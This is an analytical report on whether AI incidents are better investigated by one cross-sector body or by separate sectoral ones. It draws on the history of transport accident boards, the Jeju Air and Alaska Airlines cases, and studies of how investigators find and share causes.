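# One investigator or many: standalone and sectoral bodies for investigating AI incidents

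## What does an incident investigator do, and how can one be organised?

A hospital might use an AI model to summarise patient records while a bank uses the same model to read loan applications and an electricity grid operator uses it to help forecast demand. If the model starts to misread numbers, each organisation notices its own problems and answers to a different regulator with its own reporting rules. Someone then has to work out why the failures happened, whether they share a cause, and what other users of the model should change.

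For over a century, transport accident investigators have studied crashes, derailments and sinkings to prevent similar accidents. Governments have organised these investigators in different ways. The British and French air-accident investigators cover only aviation. The United States has one board for most of its transport, and the Swedish, Finnish and Dutch boards also investigate accidents outside transport, according to Vuorio, Stoop and Johnson (2017), in *The need to establish consistent international safety investigation guidelines*. AI could have a single investigator for all sectors, a separate one for each, or some combination.

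### Finding causes without assigning blame

A safety investigation seeks the causes of an event in order to prevent a repeat, without assigning blame or liability. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, want to bring the practice to robots that work among people. They organise it around three questions: what happened, why it happened, and how to change the system so that it does not happen again. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air-accident investigation in the member states, defines causes as any actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and states that identifying them does not imply fault or legal liability. If a nurse gives a wrong dose that an AI system proposed, the investigator's account should cover her decision, the software, the staffing of the ward and her training, but someone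 else should decide whether she was negligent.

Other institutions examine the same event for their own purposes. A regulator's enforcement staff ask whether a company broke a rule, and can penalise it if it did. Prosecutors ask whether anyone committed a crime, and civil courts decide who pays. None of them has to explain the event in full. If a company followed every rule and still had an accident, the regulator closes its case even if nobody has learned why the accident happened.

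These inquiries can run side by side. In December 2024 a Jeju Air passenger jet left the runway at Muan in South Korea, and all but two of the 181 people on board died. While the country's accident board studied the crash, the police pursued a criminal case. They raided the transport ministry in March 2026, according to Reuters' *South Korea police raid transport ministry in widening Jeju Air crash probe* (2026). In August they sought the indictment of seven ministry officials, according to 95.5 WSB's *Police seek indictments of South Korean transport officials over Jeju Air crash* (2026).

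An incident reporting system collects notices that something went wrong, with whatever explanation the reporter can offer at the time, and an investigator tests that explanation. In AI, the line between reporting and investigation is not always clear. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no consensus on whether an incident report should hold enough detail for a causal analysis or should only flag an event for a closer look. The volume of reports makes some division of labour unavoidable. Winfield and colleagues note that the English National Health Service receives more than two million reports of safety incidents a year, about 50,000 of which involve moderate to severe harm or death. Hospitals and airlines do most of their investigating in-house, in days or weeks, and look only at risks within their own organisation. A national investigator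 takes months or years, and can trace causes across companies and up to the regulator.

### From notification to follow-up

Aviation has detailed written rules for each step of an investigation. An investigator first has to hear about the event. Under the European Union regulation, as first adopted, any "person involved" who knows of an accident or serious incident must notify the investigation authority without delay. The phrase covers owners, crews, maintenance firms, designers, manufacturers, trainers, air traffic controllers and the aviation regulator's staff, and member states have to set penalties for breaches. An AI investigator would need a duty at least as wide, because signs of trouble turn up with the developer, the cloud provider, the firms that build on the model and the people who use it. Automated monitoring does not remove the need for this duty, since humans, rather than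 monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents in an analysis of generative-AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues.

Investigators need their strongest powers to secure the evidence. Until they reach an air crash, nobody may alter the site except to help the injured, for safety reasons or with permission from the authorities in control. The investigator in charge then has immediate access to the wreckage and control of the flight recorders, can examine witnesses and require them to produce information, and can read the relevant files of the operator, the manufacturer and the regulator. If a court seizes the evidence, the investigator keeps access to it. The investigator needs the court's agreement for any test that would alter or destroy a part, but may go ahead if the court has not agreed within two weeks. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair. Reuters reported that a re-examination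 of the Jeju Air wreckage more than a year after the crash found more human remains and prompted new questions about the initial response.

Many AI incidents leave no wreckage, so investigators rely on records of what users typed, what actions the system took and with what permissions, what anyone changed after deployment and who approved the change. A company can overwrite these records in the normal course of business, and an update can replace the version of the model that failed. Sidhu and colleagues add that the firm running a system may not be able to see everything its users fed into it, and that keeping fuller logs means holding more private data.

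Investigators then analyse what happened, commonly using the "Swiss cheese" model, in which safety is a stack of imperfect defences such as alarms, training, management decisions and regulation. They look for how the holes in these defences happened to line up. They always risk hindsight bias, which Vuorio and colleagues describe as judging people on evidence that nobody had at the time of the accident. To get beyond "pilot error", investigators need people to talk freely, so the law protects what they say. European rules allow witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' drafts to be used only for safety investigation.

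That protection is not complete, although Winfield and colleagues present it that way. The same article of the regulation lets a court, or another authority named in national law, release the records if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to the current investigation and future ones. In South Korea, too, the accident board could hand over internal documents only voluntarily. Police obtained a warrant and searched the board in December 2025 but booked none of its officials as suspects, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigate Jeju Air Disaster, Execute Search and Seizure*.

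The investigator then publishes a report, within twelve months if possible. If the report takes longer, the investigator issues a progress statement on each anniversary of the incident. Regulators, the manufacturer and the operator may comment on the draft, but the investigator takes instructions from nobody. It can also release urgent findings before the report is finished. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records that the board issued two urgent recommendations about helicopter traffic there on 7 March, and did not finish its investigation until early 2026.

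The recipient of a recommendation may decline it, but the European rules require it to reply within 90 days, setting out what it is doing or why it is doing nothing. The investigator then has 60 days to judge whether the reply is adequate. By its own scoring, the NTSB has closed over 13,000 recommendations, 82% of them as implemented. That figure leaves out recommendations that are still open, and it is little evidence of how many accidents the changes prevented.

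An investigator has strong powers to find out what happened but almost none to order changes, because a body that could order changes would have to investigate its own orders after the next accident. The European Union regulation therefore keeps investigation authorities out of regulatory and standard-setting work. The separation is less strict in the United States, where the NTSB also hears appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties on their licences.

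### Breadth and independence

How many sectors an investigator covers is a separate question from whether it is independent of the regulators. A standalone body is organisationally separate from the regulators and companies whose conduct it examines, while an embedded investigator is a unit inside a regulator. Either kind can cover several sectors or only one, in which case it is a sectoral body. All four combinations have existed.

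| | One sector | Several sectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded investigator** | Bureau of Aviation Safety, in the US Civil Aeronautics Board (1940–1967) | South Korea's Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board, before its transfer out of the transport ministry |
| **Standalone body** | Dutch Railway Accident Investigation Board (1956–1999) | US National Transportation Safety Board (since 1974) |

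Countries have moved between these cells one step at a time. The United States combined sectors before it made the investigator independent. The Commerce Department investigated air accidents from 1926, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated airlines, did so from 1940. In 1967 Congress made the new NTSB responsible for aviation, road, rail, marine and pipeline accidents, but placed it within the Department of Transportation. Congress removed it from the department in 1974. The Netherlands started with an independent investigator for a single sector. Its parliament created a permanent, independent board for railway accidents in 1956, according to *Flying is the safest way to travel* (Stoop and Kahan, 2005). Decades later, that board was merged into one that also covered the other transport modes.

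Like the United States, Nigeria broadened its investigator before separating it from the ministry. A 2022 law turned its aviation investigator into a bureau for air, marine, rail and tracked vehicles (Leadership, 2026), but the bureau answered to the aviation minister until March 2026, when the president approved its transfer to his own office. *Presidency takes direct control of Nigerian Safety Investigation Bureau* (Omobola, 2026) reports that the ministry had argued for keeping the bureau. Shipping and rail investigations therefore came under the aviation minister for about four years. Such histories also complicate the evidence, because if a board does better after a reform that made it both broader and more independent, we cannot tell from its record which change helped.

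The British transport investigators do not fit neatly into either row of the table. Separate branches for air, rail and marine accidents sit in the Department for Transport, an arrangement that Vuorio and colleagues call "federal". In 2005, Stoop and Kahan put Britain and Germany in a separate category, "nominal dependence but factual independence". The European rules on air accidents, of which the UK has kept its own version since leaving the European Union, require the investigator to be independent of whoever certifies aircraft, licenses crews or controls traffic, and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its task. Which ministry houses the investigator is not decisive. By that test, the air branch belongs nearer the standalone row, as long as the department does not interfere with it.

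The South Korean board, ARAIB, could once have made a similar case for itself. It stated in a presentation of its work that the minister was not directly involved in its investigations. But Asia Business Daily's *Kim Wonyi* reports that former and serving ministry officials took part in the board, and after the Jeju Air crash the bereaved families held the ministry responsible and objected to what they called a "self-investigation". They wanted scrutiny of a concrete structure near the runway, and an independent investigator was one of their central demands, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean President Lee vows all-out investigation*. By July 2026 the board was under the Prime Minister, and its new chairman was promising more independence and a faster inquiry (정, 2026, *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*). None of these accounts shows the ministry altering a finding, but the families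 had stopped trusting the board before it finished its work.

### Why investigators left the regulators

Aviation separated accident investigation from blame before it made investigators independent of the state. Stoop and Kahan explain that the early industry treated safety as a shared problem and believed that keeping the public's trust required a common way of learning without blame. Lessons also had to reach the whole industry promptly, so investigations had to be separate from court proceedings, which focus on individual responsibility and liability. Annex 13, later added to the 1944 Chicago treaty that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, keeps technical investigations of accidents strictly separate from judicial ones.

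Investigators took longer to become independent of government. Stoop and Kahan trace the debate to about 1937, after a series of major crashes, and say the real pressure for independence came in the 1960s. Progress was slow because governments owned airlines and supplied the experts who investigated them. The US Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The department regulates transport and runs parts of it, so an accident may expose the department's failings.

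In January 2024, for example, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The NTSB found that four bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and traced the accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory staff. It also found that ineffective surveillance and audit planning by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), contributed to the accident. Investigators employed by the FAA might have reported the same thing, but they would have had a conflict of interest because they would have been criticising their employer.

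It is hard to establish how much this independence has improved safety. Stoop and Kahan estimate that aviation became about 200 times safer between 1945 and 2004, but they say it is still debated whether accident investigation was a main contributor. Separating investigators from regulators also has a drawback, because regulators know the technology and hold much of the data. Under the European rules, regulators are therefore invited to take part as advisers. They can examine the wreckage, suggest lines of questioning and receive documents, but they do not attend the meetings where investigators determine causes or draft recommendations.

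### AI incidents, near misses and domains

Applying any of this to AI requires a definition of an AI incident, and Sidhu and colleagues compare the competing ones. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counts events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm" and requires only that an AI system be "implicated". The second, looser definition is better for an investigator, because the inquiry has to find out whether the system caused the harm, and a definition that required the answer in advance would exclude doubtful cases.

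A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Investigators value near misses because they can reveal the same weaknesses as an accident without the casualties. For example, an airline that looks into a rejected take-off may find a badly specified maintenance procedure. European aviation law uses the term "serious incident" for a near miss with a high probability of an accident, whereas the EU's AI Act uses it for an event in which someone has died or other serious harm has actually occurred. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

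They also don't settle how to count incidents. An air crash has a place and a time, whereas one model can do a little harm in each of thousands of deployments over several months. If each harm counts as a separate incident, it goes to its own sector's investigator, who may find it too small to investigate. If they all count as one incident, it needs a lead investigator, the body that directs an inquiry when several have a claim to it.

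"Across domains" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the same product fails in several sectors, as in the example of the hospital, the bank and the grid operator. These failures may have a shared cause in a model, supplier or development practice common to the sectors. They may equally have local causes in how each organisation installed, used or supervised the system. For example, the model may have been no worse than its makers had warned, but the hospital had stopped checking the model's summaries. An investigator can only tell which by examining more than one of the cases.

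It can also mean a single event that spreads. If a faulty AI forecast leads the grid operator to cut power, the hospital and the bank suffer even if neither uses AI. Because the cause is in one sector and the damage is in several, the investigators mainly need to agree on who leads and who shares evidence.

Unrelated products may also fail in similar ways. A bank's credit model and a hospital's tool for predicting infections, from different makers, might both lose accuracy because the people they assess have changed since training. There is no common supplier to question and no shared product to withdraw from both markets. The bank's investigator could still learn from the hospital's how to spot such changes earlier, and a published report might be enough for that.

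## How could lessons pass from one sector to another inside one body?

Cross-sector learning happens when a finding or method from one sector changes how another investigates or prevents failures. A published report leads to this only if someone in the other sector reads it, sees how it applies and changes something. Putting the investigators for hospitals, banks and power grids in one organisation could make each of those steps more likely, but doesn't guarantee any of them. Sharing offices and a payroll system saves money but does not count as cross-sector learning.

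For *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2011) interviewed investigators at three Scandinavian boards that had grown to cover several sectors. Investigators at one board shared premises but did almost no joint work, and they considered each sector "too specialised" to gain from the others. Another board used one method across sectors, gave all its investigators the same basic training, kept a common pool of specialists and let colleagues help on each other's large cases.

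### Five routes

The most practical argument for a broad body is that it could have enough cases to keep specialists busy. A body that covers only one sector may have too few to employ a psychologist, or an engineer who can reproduce a model's faulty output. None of the three boards had more than four dedicated railway investigators, most of them from technical or operational backgrounds. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits interact with equipment and working conditions, did not routinely join cases at any of the boards. Specialists who worked across several sectors would bring what they learned in one to the next. Someone who has learned in an intensive care unit why nurses silence alarms would know what to ask when operators in a grid control room ignore warnings from a forecasting system. She would have to join early, while the alarm logs still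 exist, and have enough standing to change the lead investigator's explanation.

Mauriño (2023), in *Multimodality in transport accidents*, separates collecting evidence from analysing it. Most investigation bodies give both jobs to the same people, and he thinks they are wrong to assume that people skilled at one are skilled at the other. A broad body could divide its work this way, leaving collection to people who know each sector and sharing its analysts across sectors. But aviation has never agreed on what an analyst should know or do, so an AI body would have to define the role itself. Sectors could also share some of the collection, because getting a model's version history from its developer is much the same task whether the customer is a bank or a hospital.

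A common method would let investigators compare their cases. If one files "staff ignored the warning" and another files "inadequate human oversight", a search for one will not find the other. Investigators need the same categories and some check that they apply them consistently. Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012), in *Accident investigation*, cite a 2001 survey of 49 organisations in 15 European countries that showed little agreement on method. Only a fifth recommended a specific method. Between them they named 14 methods, and eight of those came from a single organisation each.

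A bad method can spread between sectors as easily as a good one. Mauriño traces the idea of a "probable cause" to a 1934 amendment to American aviation law, from which it passed to other modes of transport. He accepts the idea for accidents caused by broken parts, but thinks it misleads when accidents arise from people, technology and organisations together, because it draws attention to one factor among many. He lists a dozen countries that have dropped it, including Canada, France and Britain, while the United States keeps it because federal law requires it. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008) found that methods typically lag 20 years or more behind changes in technology and society. A body that imposed one method on its AI cases would have to revise it often and let investigators depart from it if they explained why.

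Staff can also help on each other's cases. After a large incident, colleagues from another sector can conduct interviews or build the timeline. They see how another team works and may question habits that its members no longer notice. They need the same basic training to be useful within days, and their managers have to release them from their own backlog. Releasing them is difficult when resources are scarce. Interviewees at all three Scandinavian boards complained of such scarcity, and the small railway teams sometimes struggled to finish a report within their twelve-month target. A borrowed investigator who only takes notes helps with the workload but may learn very little.

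An investigator can also pass lessons between sectors by studying groups of finished cases. Wood and Allford (2025), in *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, set out a procedure: fix the aim and scope, select the cases, choose categories, code each case, then analyse the results and draw lessons. A study of AI incidents might examine how often staff had stopped checking a system's output, and how long after installation. Mauriño reports that a few accident bodies have a permanent unit for such work, independent of their investigations. Without that separation, the next major accident would probably take all the staff away from the study. The unit also needs enough comparable files. Wood and Allford put the quality of cases ahead of their number, and they caution against using machine learning on small, mixed collections of incidents. A new AI investigator would have only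 such a collection for some years.

Lastly, a broad body could keep a single list of its recommendations. One company may not act on another's advice even when both fly the same aircraft. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) recounts that after an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. With a single list, staff could see that they had asked a hospital and a bank for the same fix, and raise it with the supplier.

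This route depends on the law as well as on good record-keeping. Sweden's all-hazards board, whose remit goes beyond transport, may address its recommendations only to regulators, according to *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017). An AI body under that rule would have to persuade each sector's regulator to pass the lesson on. Someone also has to write recommendations that make sense outside the original case. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators from healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, found that the recommendation phase was comparatively brief and poorly supported.

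### Why a broad body might still learn little

Cedergren and Petersen, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, say investigators stop tracing causes back when the information runs out, when they reach a familiar kind of fault that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. What seems familiar or fixable depends on their training. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, who examined eight investigation manuals, called this problem "what-you-look-for-is-what-you-find". Cedergren and Petersen saw it in their interviews and in the boards' railway reports, where investigators who were former drivers, maintenance staff and traffic controllers wrote mostly about equipment and front-line actions.

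A Swedish case shows that mixed teams may not help with this, although we would expect them to, since a nurse and a software engineer would stop investigating at different points. In October 2010 a patient recovering from heart surgery at a university hospital died after doctors, short of intensive-care beds, moved her to another unit for the night. The hospital, the healthcare regulator and the all-hazards board each investigated her death. The hospital's team wrote 14 pages in four months, while the board, which had a behavioural scientist on its team and five outside specialists to consult, wrote 81 pages in 33 months.

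The hospital and the board each listed four causes, and three of the four were essentially the same: a poor handover between staff, unclear arrangements for patients lodged in another unit, and the staff's understanding of the heart monitor. Every cause on both lists arose inside the hospital, in roughly the last six hours of the patient's life. The regulator, which had to review the hospital's inquiry, worked from the hospital's account. None of the three investigated why Swedish hospitals so often run short of intensive-care beds. The board found 17 reports of adverse events involving heart monitoring in the same unit, and noted that the monitor's manual was 366 pages long. But it accepted the manufacturer's view that the equipment had no fault, and did not examine how the staff interacted with the monitor.

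The comparison rests on one death, apparently the board's first healthcare case. Wrigstad and colleagues also assume that investigators choose causes rather than discover them, which many investigators would dispute. They acknowledge that the hospital's finished inquiry may have influenced the later ones. Still, the board had breadth, time and specialists, and it produced much the same explanation as five hospital employees.

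Established boards have had similar trouble. In 2012, Dien and colleagues judged from published documents that American, British and French transport investigators still concentrated on technical failures and front-line staff. They add that the US Chemical Safety Board had completed dozens of investigations before its first thorough organisational analysis, which examined the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. But the NTSB's inquiry into the Boeing door plug shows that this habit can change.

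People also dismiss accidents that happen elsewhere. *Distancing Through Differencing*, by Cook and Woods, describes a chemical fire during maintenance on a machine at a large high-technology plant. The organisation was effective by almost any standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers took a narrow view of the precursor event. Cook and Woods use the term "distancing" for reviewers' habit of dwelling on the differences, real or imagined, between the place where something went wrong and their own. The Scandinavian investigators who thought their sectors "too specialised" may have been doing this. Lessons can also fail to cross borders within one industry. *Understanding industry learning behaviours in the context of safety* (2025), which compares railways in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, lists weak motivation, legal restrictions and the loss of corporate memory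 among the barriers to learning across borders.

Sometimes the differences between sectors are real, as when a bank can reverse a mistaken payment but a hospital cannot reverse a death. Mauriño thinks that aviation's successes may not transfer to other modes of transport but that the lessons of its failures certainly do. His evidence does not justify that much confidence. A better safeguard would be to require anyone who doubts that a lesson transfers to name the difference between the sectors and explain why it matters to the cause. For example, if traders had stopped checking a reliable-looking summary, the fact that nurses do a different job would not explain why they would go on checking one.

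The last obstacle is that a broad remit can leave a body with less expertise in each sector. On a fixed budget, employing a specialist who works across several sectors may mean having one fewer investigator who knows a single sector well. Cedergren and Petersen want more specialists, but they have no doubt that some investigators on each case need deep knowledge of the sector. A generalist who doesn't know how a ward runs at night may not realise that a record is missing, or may accept an explanation that a nurse would question. Jargon makes this worse. Mauriño complains that aviation reports are full of unexplained abbreviations and assume technical knowledge, so even a willing colleague from another sector may struggle to learn from them.

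### What airlines learned from varied failures

Organisational researchers have tested a related idea, that organisations learn more from varied failures than from similar ones. An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents the airline had within a year. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics had checked an engine warning and forgotten to replace the drive covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked for a common cause and found that its emphasis on punctual departures had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics, whereas two de-icing accidents might have led only to a new rule about ice.

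To see whether this held generally, Haunschild and Sullivan took the 1,346 accidents and incidents that 310 US airlines had between 1983 and 1997. Two coders read the NTSB's reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error, turbulence and inadequate supervision by the airline. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured variety with an entropy index:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

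Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores about 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores about 1.10. They calculated the index within each event and across all of an airline's events in a year. Events from one year earlier had full weight, those from two years earlier had two-thirds, and those from three years earlier had one-third.

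Haunschild and Sullivan measured accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, which averaged about four. Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes later had fewer events, after adjustment for size, age, profitability, the number and severity of past events, and the experience of the whole industry. A rise of one standard deviation in variety within events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same rise in variety across events with 1.66 fewer. The association grew stronger when they left out 516 events whose causes airlines could do little about. Repeating the same type of error reduced later errors of that type only where the events had a single cause.

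Haunschild and Sullivan found that specialist and generalist airlines learned differently. They classified airlines by the number and mix of aircraft types flown, so Southwest, though large, counted as a specialist because it flew only one type. Specialists improved after a varied set of failures, but generalists showed no such effect. Generalists' failure rates fell as the industry accumulated experience, which had no detectable effect on specialists. When the dividing line between the two groups was moved, only the largest carriers failed to benefit from variety. The researchers explain this by saying that complex organisations are more political, hierarchical and compartmentalised, so people in one part don't learn what happened in another. They cite earlier studies of banks and hotels that also found specialists gained more from their own experience.

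Another possible reading is that a little more variety may have added less for the generalists because their events were already about five times as varied as the specialists', on the index across events. A further weakness of the measure is that it comes from investigators' reports, so an airline could score high because its accidents had many kinds of cause or because the NTSB had looked harder for them. Haunschild and Sullivan raise a similar doubt about their finding that varied causes preceded fewer pilot errors, since investigators may just have become less inclined to blame pilots.

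The study is at best indirect evidence about how to design an investigator. An airline can apply what it learns to its own training or maintenance, whereas an investigator has to persuade others to change theirs. All the variety in the study was also within aviation, and a pilot error and a maintenance error at one airline have far more in common than a misread scan and a mistaken loan refusal. Most importantly, the same multimodal agency investigated every airline in the sample, so the data cannot show what a broader or narrower investigator would have achieved.

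Even the analogy with airlines is ambiguous. A single-sector investigator resembles a specialist airline, and specialists learned well from varied failures. A broad body looks more like a generalist airline, with the internal divisions that may have kept large carriers from learning. But generalists did learn from the rest of the industry, and Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that this was perhaps because they had departments to analyse industry data. If so, a broad body would do best to protect a unit for cross-sector studies and not rely on its investigators to learn from each other.

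### Signs that a route is working

To tell whether lessons are passing between sectors, an outside reviewer would need to see something change in one sector because of a case in another. Organisation charts and staff numbers cannot show this, and the reviewer would also have to avoid relying on measures that record only activity.

| Route | Sign that it is working | Easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
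| Shared specialists | The same specialist works on cases in two sectors, and the draft explanations change after she joins | A long list of specialists on call |
| One method | Investigators from different sectors code the same test case alike, and a search brings up matching causes | A common manual |
| Help on each other's cases | An investigator returns to her own sector and asks for evidence she would not previously have requested | Hours lent to other teams |
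| Cross-sector studies | A sector fixes a weakness that others have reported before it has a serious failure of its own | The number of studies published |
| One list of recommendations | Organisations in several sectors act on the same recommendation, and staff reopen it if the problem appears in a new sector | The total number of recommendations closed |

To show that lessons pass between its teams, the body would have to keep dated records of where its ideas came from. Suppose the hospital team finds in March that a model lost accuracy because its developer had changed how it handled missing values. In April, the grid team cites the hospital case when asking its own supplier about missing values. That would be good evidence that a lesson had passed. But if the grid team had learned of the case from the hospital team's published report, two separate investigators could have shared the lesson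 just as well.

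## Do boards that cover several sectors investigate more deeply?

Cedergren and Petersen interviewed investigators and also counted the causes in the three boards' railway reports. Their study comes closest to testing whether boards that cover several sectors investigate more deeply. Investigating more deeply can mean finding more causes, or tracing them further, past the equipment and the front-line staff to the company's management and the regulator. For example, a report on a misread scan could list thirty faults in the software and the radiologist's routine without explaining why the hospital had stopped paying for second readings.

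### Causes in 35 railway reports

Cedergren and Petersen studied every railway accident report that the boards issued in 2008 and 2009, except thematic studies and reports on tram and subway accidents. They call the boards A, B and C, but the founding dates they give match those of the Swedish, Norwegian and Danish boards in Sverre Røed-Larsen and John Stoop's history of the Nordic boards, which appears in the seminar proceedings *Accident Investigation and Learning to Improve Safety Management in Complex System* (Paul, Marsden and colleagues, 2019).

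One of the two researchers read the analysis section of each report and marked every sentence that gave a cause, meaning a factor that was necessary for the accident but could not have produced it alone. Causes included errors and broken parts, but also shortage of time or money, misunderstandings, and ordinary actions that did harm only in combination with something else. About three-quarters of the causes were departures from what somebody expected, such as a driver failing to check that the brakes worked.

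The coder then placed each cause at one of three levels. The lowest level covered equipment, physical processes and the actions of staff. The middle level covered the company and its management, for example how it organised maintenance. The highest level covered regulators, industry associations and government, and would include confusion between authorities over who was responsible for safety at a level crossing.

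To check the coding, a second person who was new to the material coded about a third of the reports. The two coders agreed on 80% of the sentences they marked as causes and assigned 96% of those to the same level. The levels are therefore more reliable than the counts, but the boards differed mainly in the counts.

| | Sweden | Norway | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Transport, military, mining, nuclear and chemical accidents | Air, rail, road and sea | Air and rail |
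| Investigating rail accidents since | 1990 | 2002 | 2004 |
| Staff | 22 | 40 | 14 |
| Railway reports studied | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Average pages per report | 44 | 24 | 13 |
| Median causes per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Causes at technical and staff level | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Causes at company level | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Causes at regulator level | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The typical Swedish report listed 13 times as many causes as the typical Danish one, but the boards divided their attention between the three levels in much the same way.

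### Was breadth the reason?

Cedergren and Petersen used interviews with two representatives of each board to explain the counts. Norway's board had a common method, training and specialists, and Sweden's also worked across sectors. The teams on Denmark's board shared only premises, and the board had no human factors specialist. The boards that cooperated across sectors also found more causes, so the researchers conclude that a multimodal board has the potential to investigate more thoroughly if it uses its advantages.

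The data can't show that a multimodal board would do better than a single-mode agency, because all three boards were multimodal. Denmark's is the closest to a single-mode agency, since it was in effect two small investigative bodies in one organisation. But a comparison with it would rest on one agency with 14 employees and eight railway reports.

The ranking of the boards is weak evidence too. Sweden had the broadest remit and found the most causes, Norway came second on both, and Denmark came third. Even if breadth made no difference, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Ranking the boards by experience also gives the same order, since by 2008 the Swedish board had investigated rail accidents for 18 years and the Danish board for four. Ranking them by cooperation gives a different order, because Cedergren and Petersen found cooperation strongest in Norway, where the typical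 report had fewer than half as many causes as in Sweden.

Much of the difference comes from the length of the reports. Dividing causes by pages gives about 1.7 per page in Sweden and 1.3 in both Norway and Denmark. This measure is rough because the page counts include uncoded appendices, but it removes the gap between the boards that cooperated most and least. The Danish reports also varied widely. The eight reports contained 135 causes, an average of 17, but the median was 6, so four of them must have contained over 80% of the total. Perhaps those four accidents were more complicated. The researchers did not match accidents across countries, although they thought the mix was similar enough to compare.

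The case for breadth is even weaker when depth means how far investigators traced the causes. At every board, at least two-thirds of the causes were technical or concerned front-line staff, and at most one in twenty concerned regulators or government. Companies and regulators together accounted for 32% of the causes in Norway, 28% in Sweden and 22% in Denmark, which is the order we would expect if cooperation helped. Cedergren and Petersen do not regard these gaps as significant. Caution is sensible because sentences from one report all describe the same accident, so they aren't independent observations.

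In absolute numbers, Swedish reports did list more causes related to management and regulators, averaging about 21 per report, against ten in Norway and four in Denmark. A railway company would have more to work with in the Swedish reports, but it would also have to read through more than fifty causes about equipment and staff.

The researchers interpret their results inconsistently. The Danish board had no formal method but divided its attention between the levels much as the others did, so they infer that formal methods have little influence on that division. The same reasoning implies that breadth has little influence either. Their best reply would be that none of the boards had yet made full use of its breadth. For example, none employed a specialist in how regulators and governments contribute to accidents. A broad board with such specialists might produce different reports, but we can't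 tell from these three boards.

The timing also weakens the link between the interviews and the counts. The interviews took place in 2010, while the reports came out in 2008 and 2009 after a year or more of work. Norway's board had added road accidents in 2005 and shipping only in 2008, so some of the cooperation its investigators described may have started after they finished the reports. The researchers acknowledge this and say that only a study following boards over time could show what a change of structure does.

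Above all, a count of causes does not measure learning. The researchers coded only the analysis sections, so their figures do not cover the boards' recommendations or whether any railway made changes. A report's length can also be misleading, as with the same Swedish board's long report on the hospital death.

### Why countries merged their boards

Stoop and Røed-Larsen have described the move from sectoral to multimodal boards in several papers. *Public safety investigations* (2009) traces how major events outside transport led governments to extend accident investigation to new fields and forced existing boards to adapt their remits and methods. It is a historical overview, and Stoop and Røed-Larsen concede that such a wide inventory "lacks analytic rigor on specific topics".

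A contribution to the 2019 proceedings from Paul and colleagues recommends more multimodal boards because accidents in different sectors have so much in common in how they happen, how they are investigated and how they can be prevented. It also recommends extending some boards to natural disasters. But it argues that such a wide remit suits small countries best, and that large ones may do better with separate bodies that keep in close contact. This is mainly an argument about caseload, since a large country may have enough cases in each sector to keep specialists busy.

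Remits can also become too wide. Stoop and Roed-Larsen (2012), in *Modern accident investigation*, observe that "investigation" has become an umbrella term for inquiries into anything from genocide to economic fraud, and that accident investigators need to reassess what is distinctive about their work. An AI investigator could soon face the same problem, since people might ask it to look into both discriminatory hiring tools and fraud. Those inquiries need different evidence from a crash investigation, and may not be safety investigations at all.

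The history suggests that a board covering several sectors may help start investigations in a sector that has none, whether or not it investigates more deeply. Stoop and Kahan found in 2005 that modern, independent investigation of shipping accidents generally existed only in countries with multimodal boards, such as Canada, Finland and the Netherlands. Shipping had a tradition of judging its own members, and a broad board could bring in the practice aviation had developed. Stoop and Kahan admit that progress was slow. The old Dutch maritime board resisted the merger for several years, and the joint Swedish and Finnish investigation of the *Estonia* ferry disaster is not highly regarded. Merging boards is also not the only way to get independent investigation, since Britain's marine branch became independent in practice without a merger.

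According to Stoop and Kahan, small countries also wanted economies of scale, and parliaments often set up multimodal boards after a major accident had shaken public confidence. That timing makes simple comparisons of accident numbers misleading. If a country merges its investigators after an exceptionally bad year, the next few years will probably look better whatever the new board does.

### Comparisons across agencies

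Since 2015, researchers have compared the written output of several agencies, mostly in aviation. *Tracing New Safety Thinking Practices in Safety Investigation Reports* (2019) covers 277 reports published between 1999 and 2016, drawn at random from the websites of five aviation authorities. Its framework consists of nine approaches that safety researchers favour and three types of accident model. The five authorities differed on half of these 12 items, and only one item changed significantly over the 17 years. Very few reports used a systemic model, which explains an accident by how the parts of a system interacted instead of by a chain of events.

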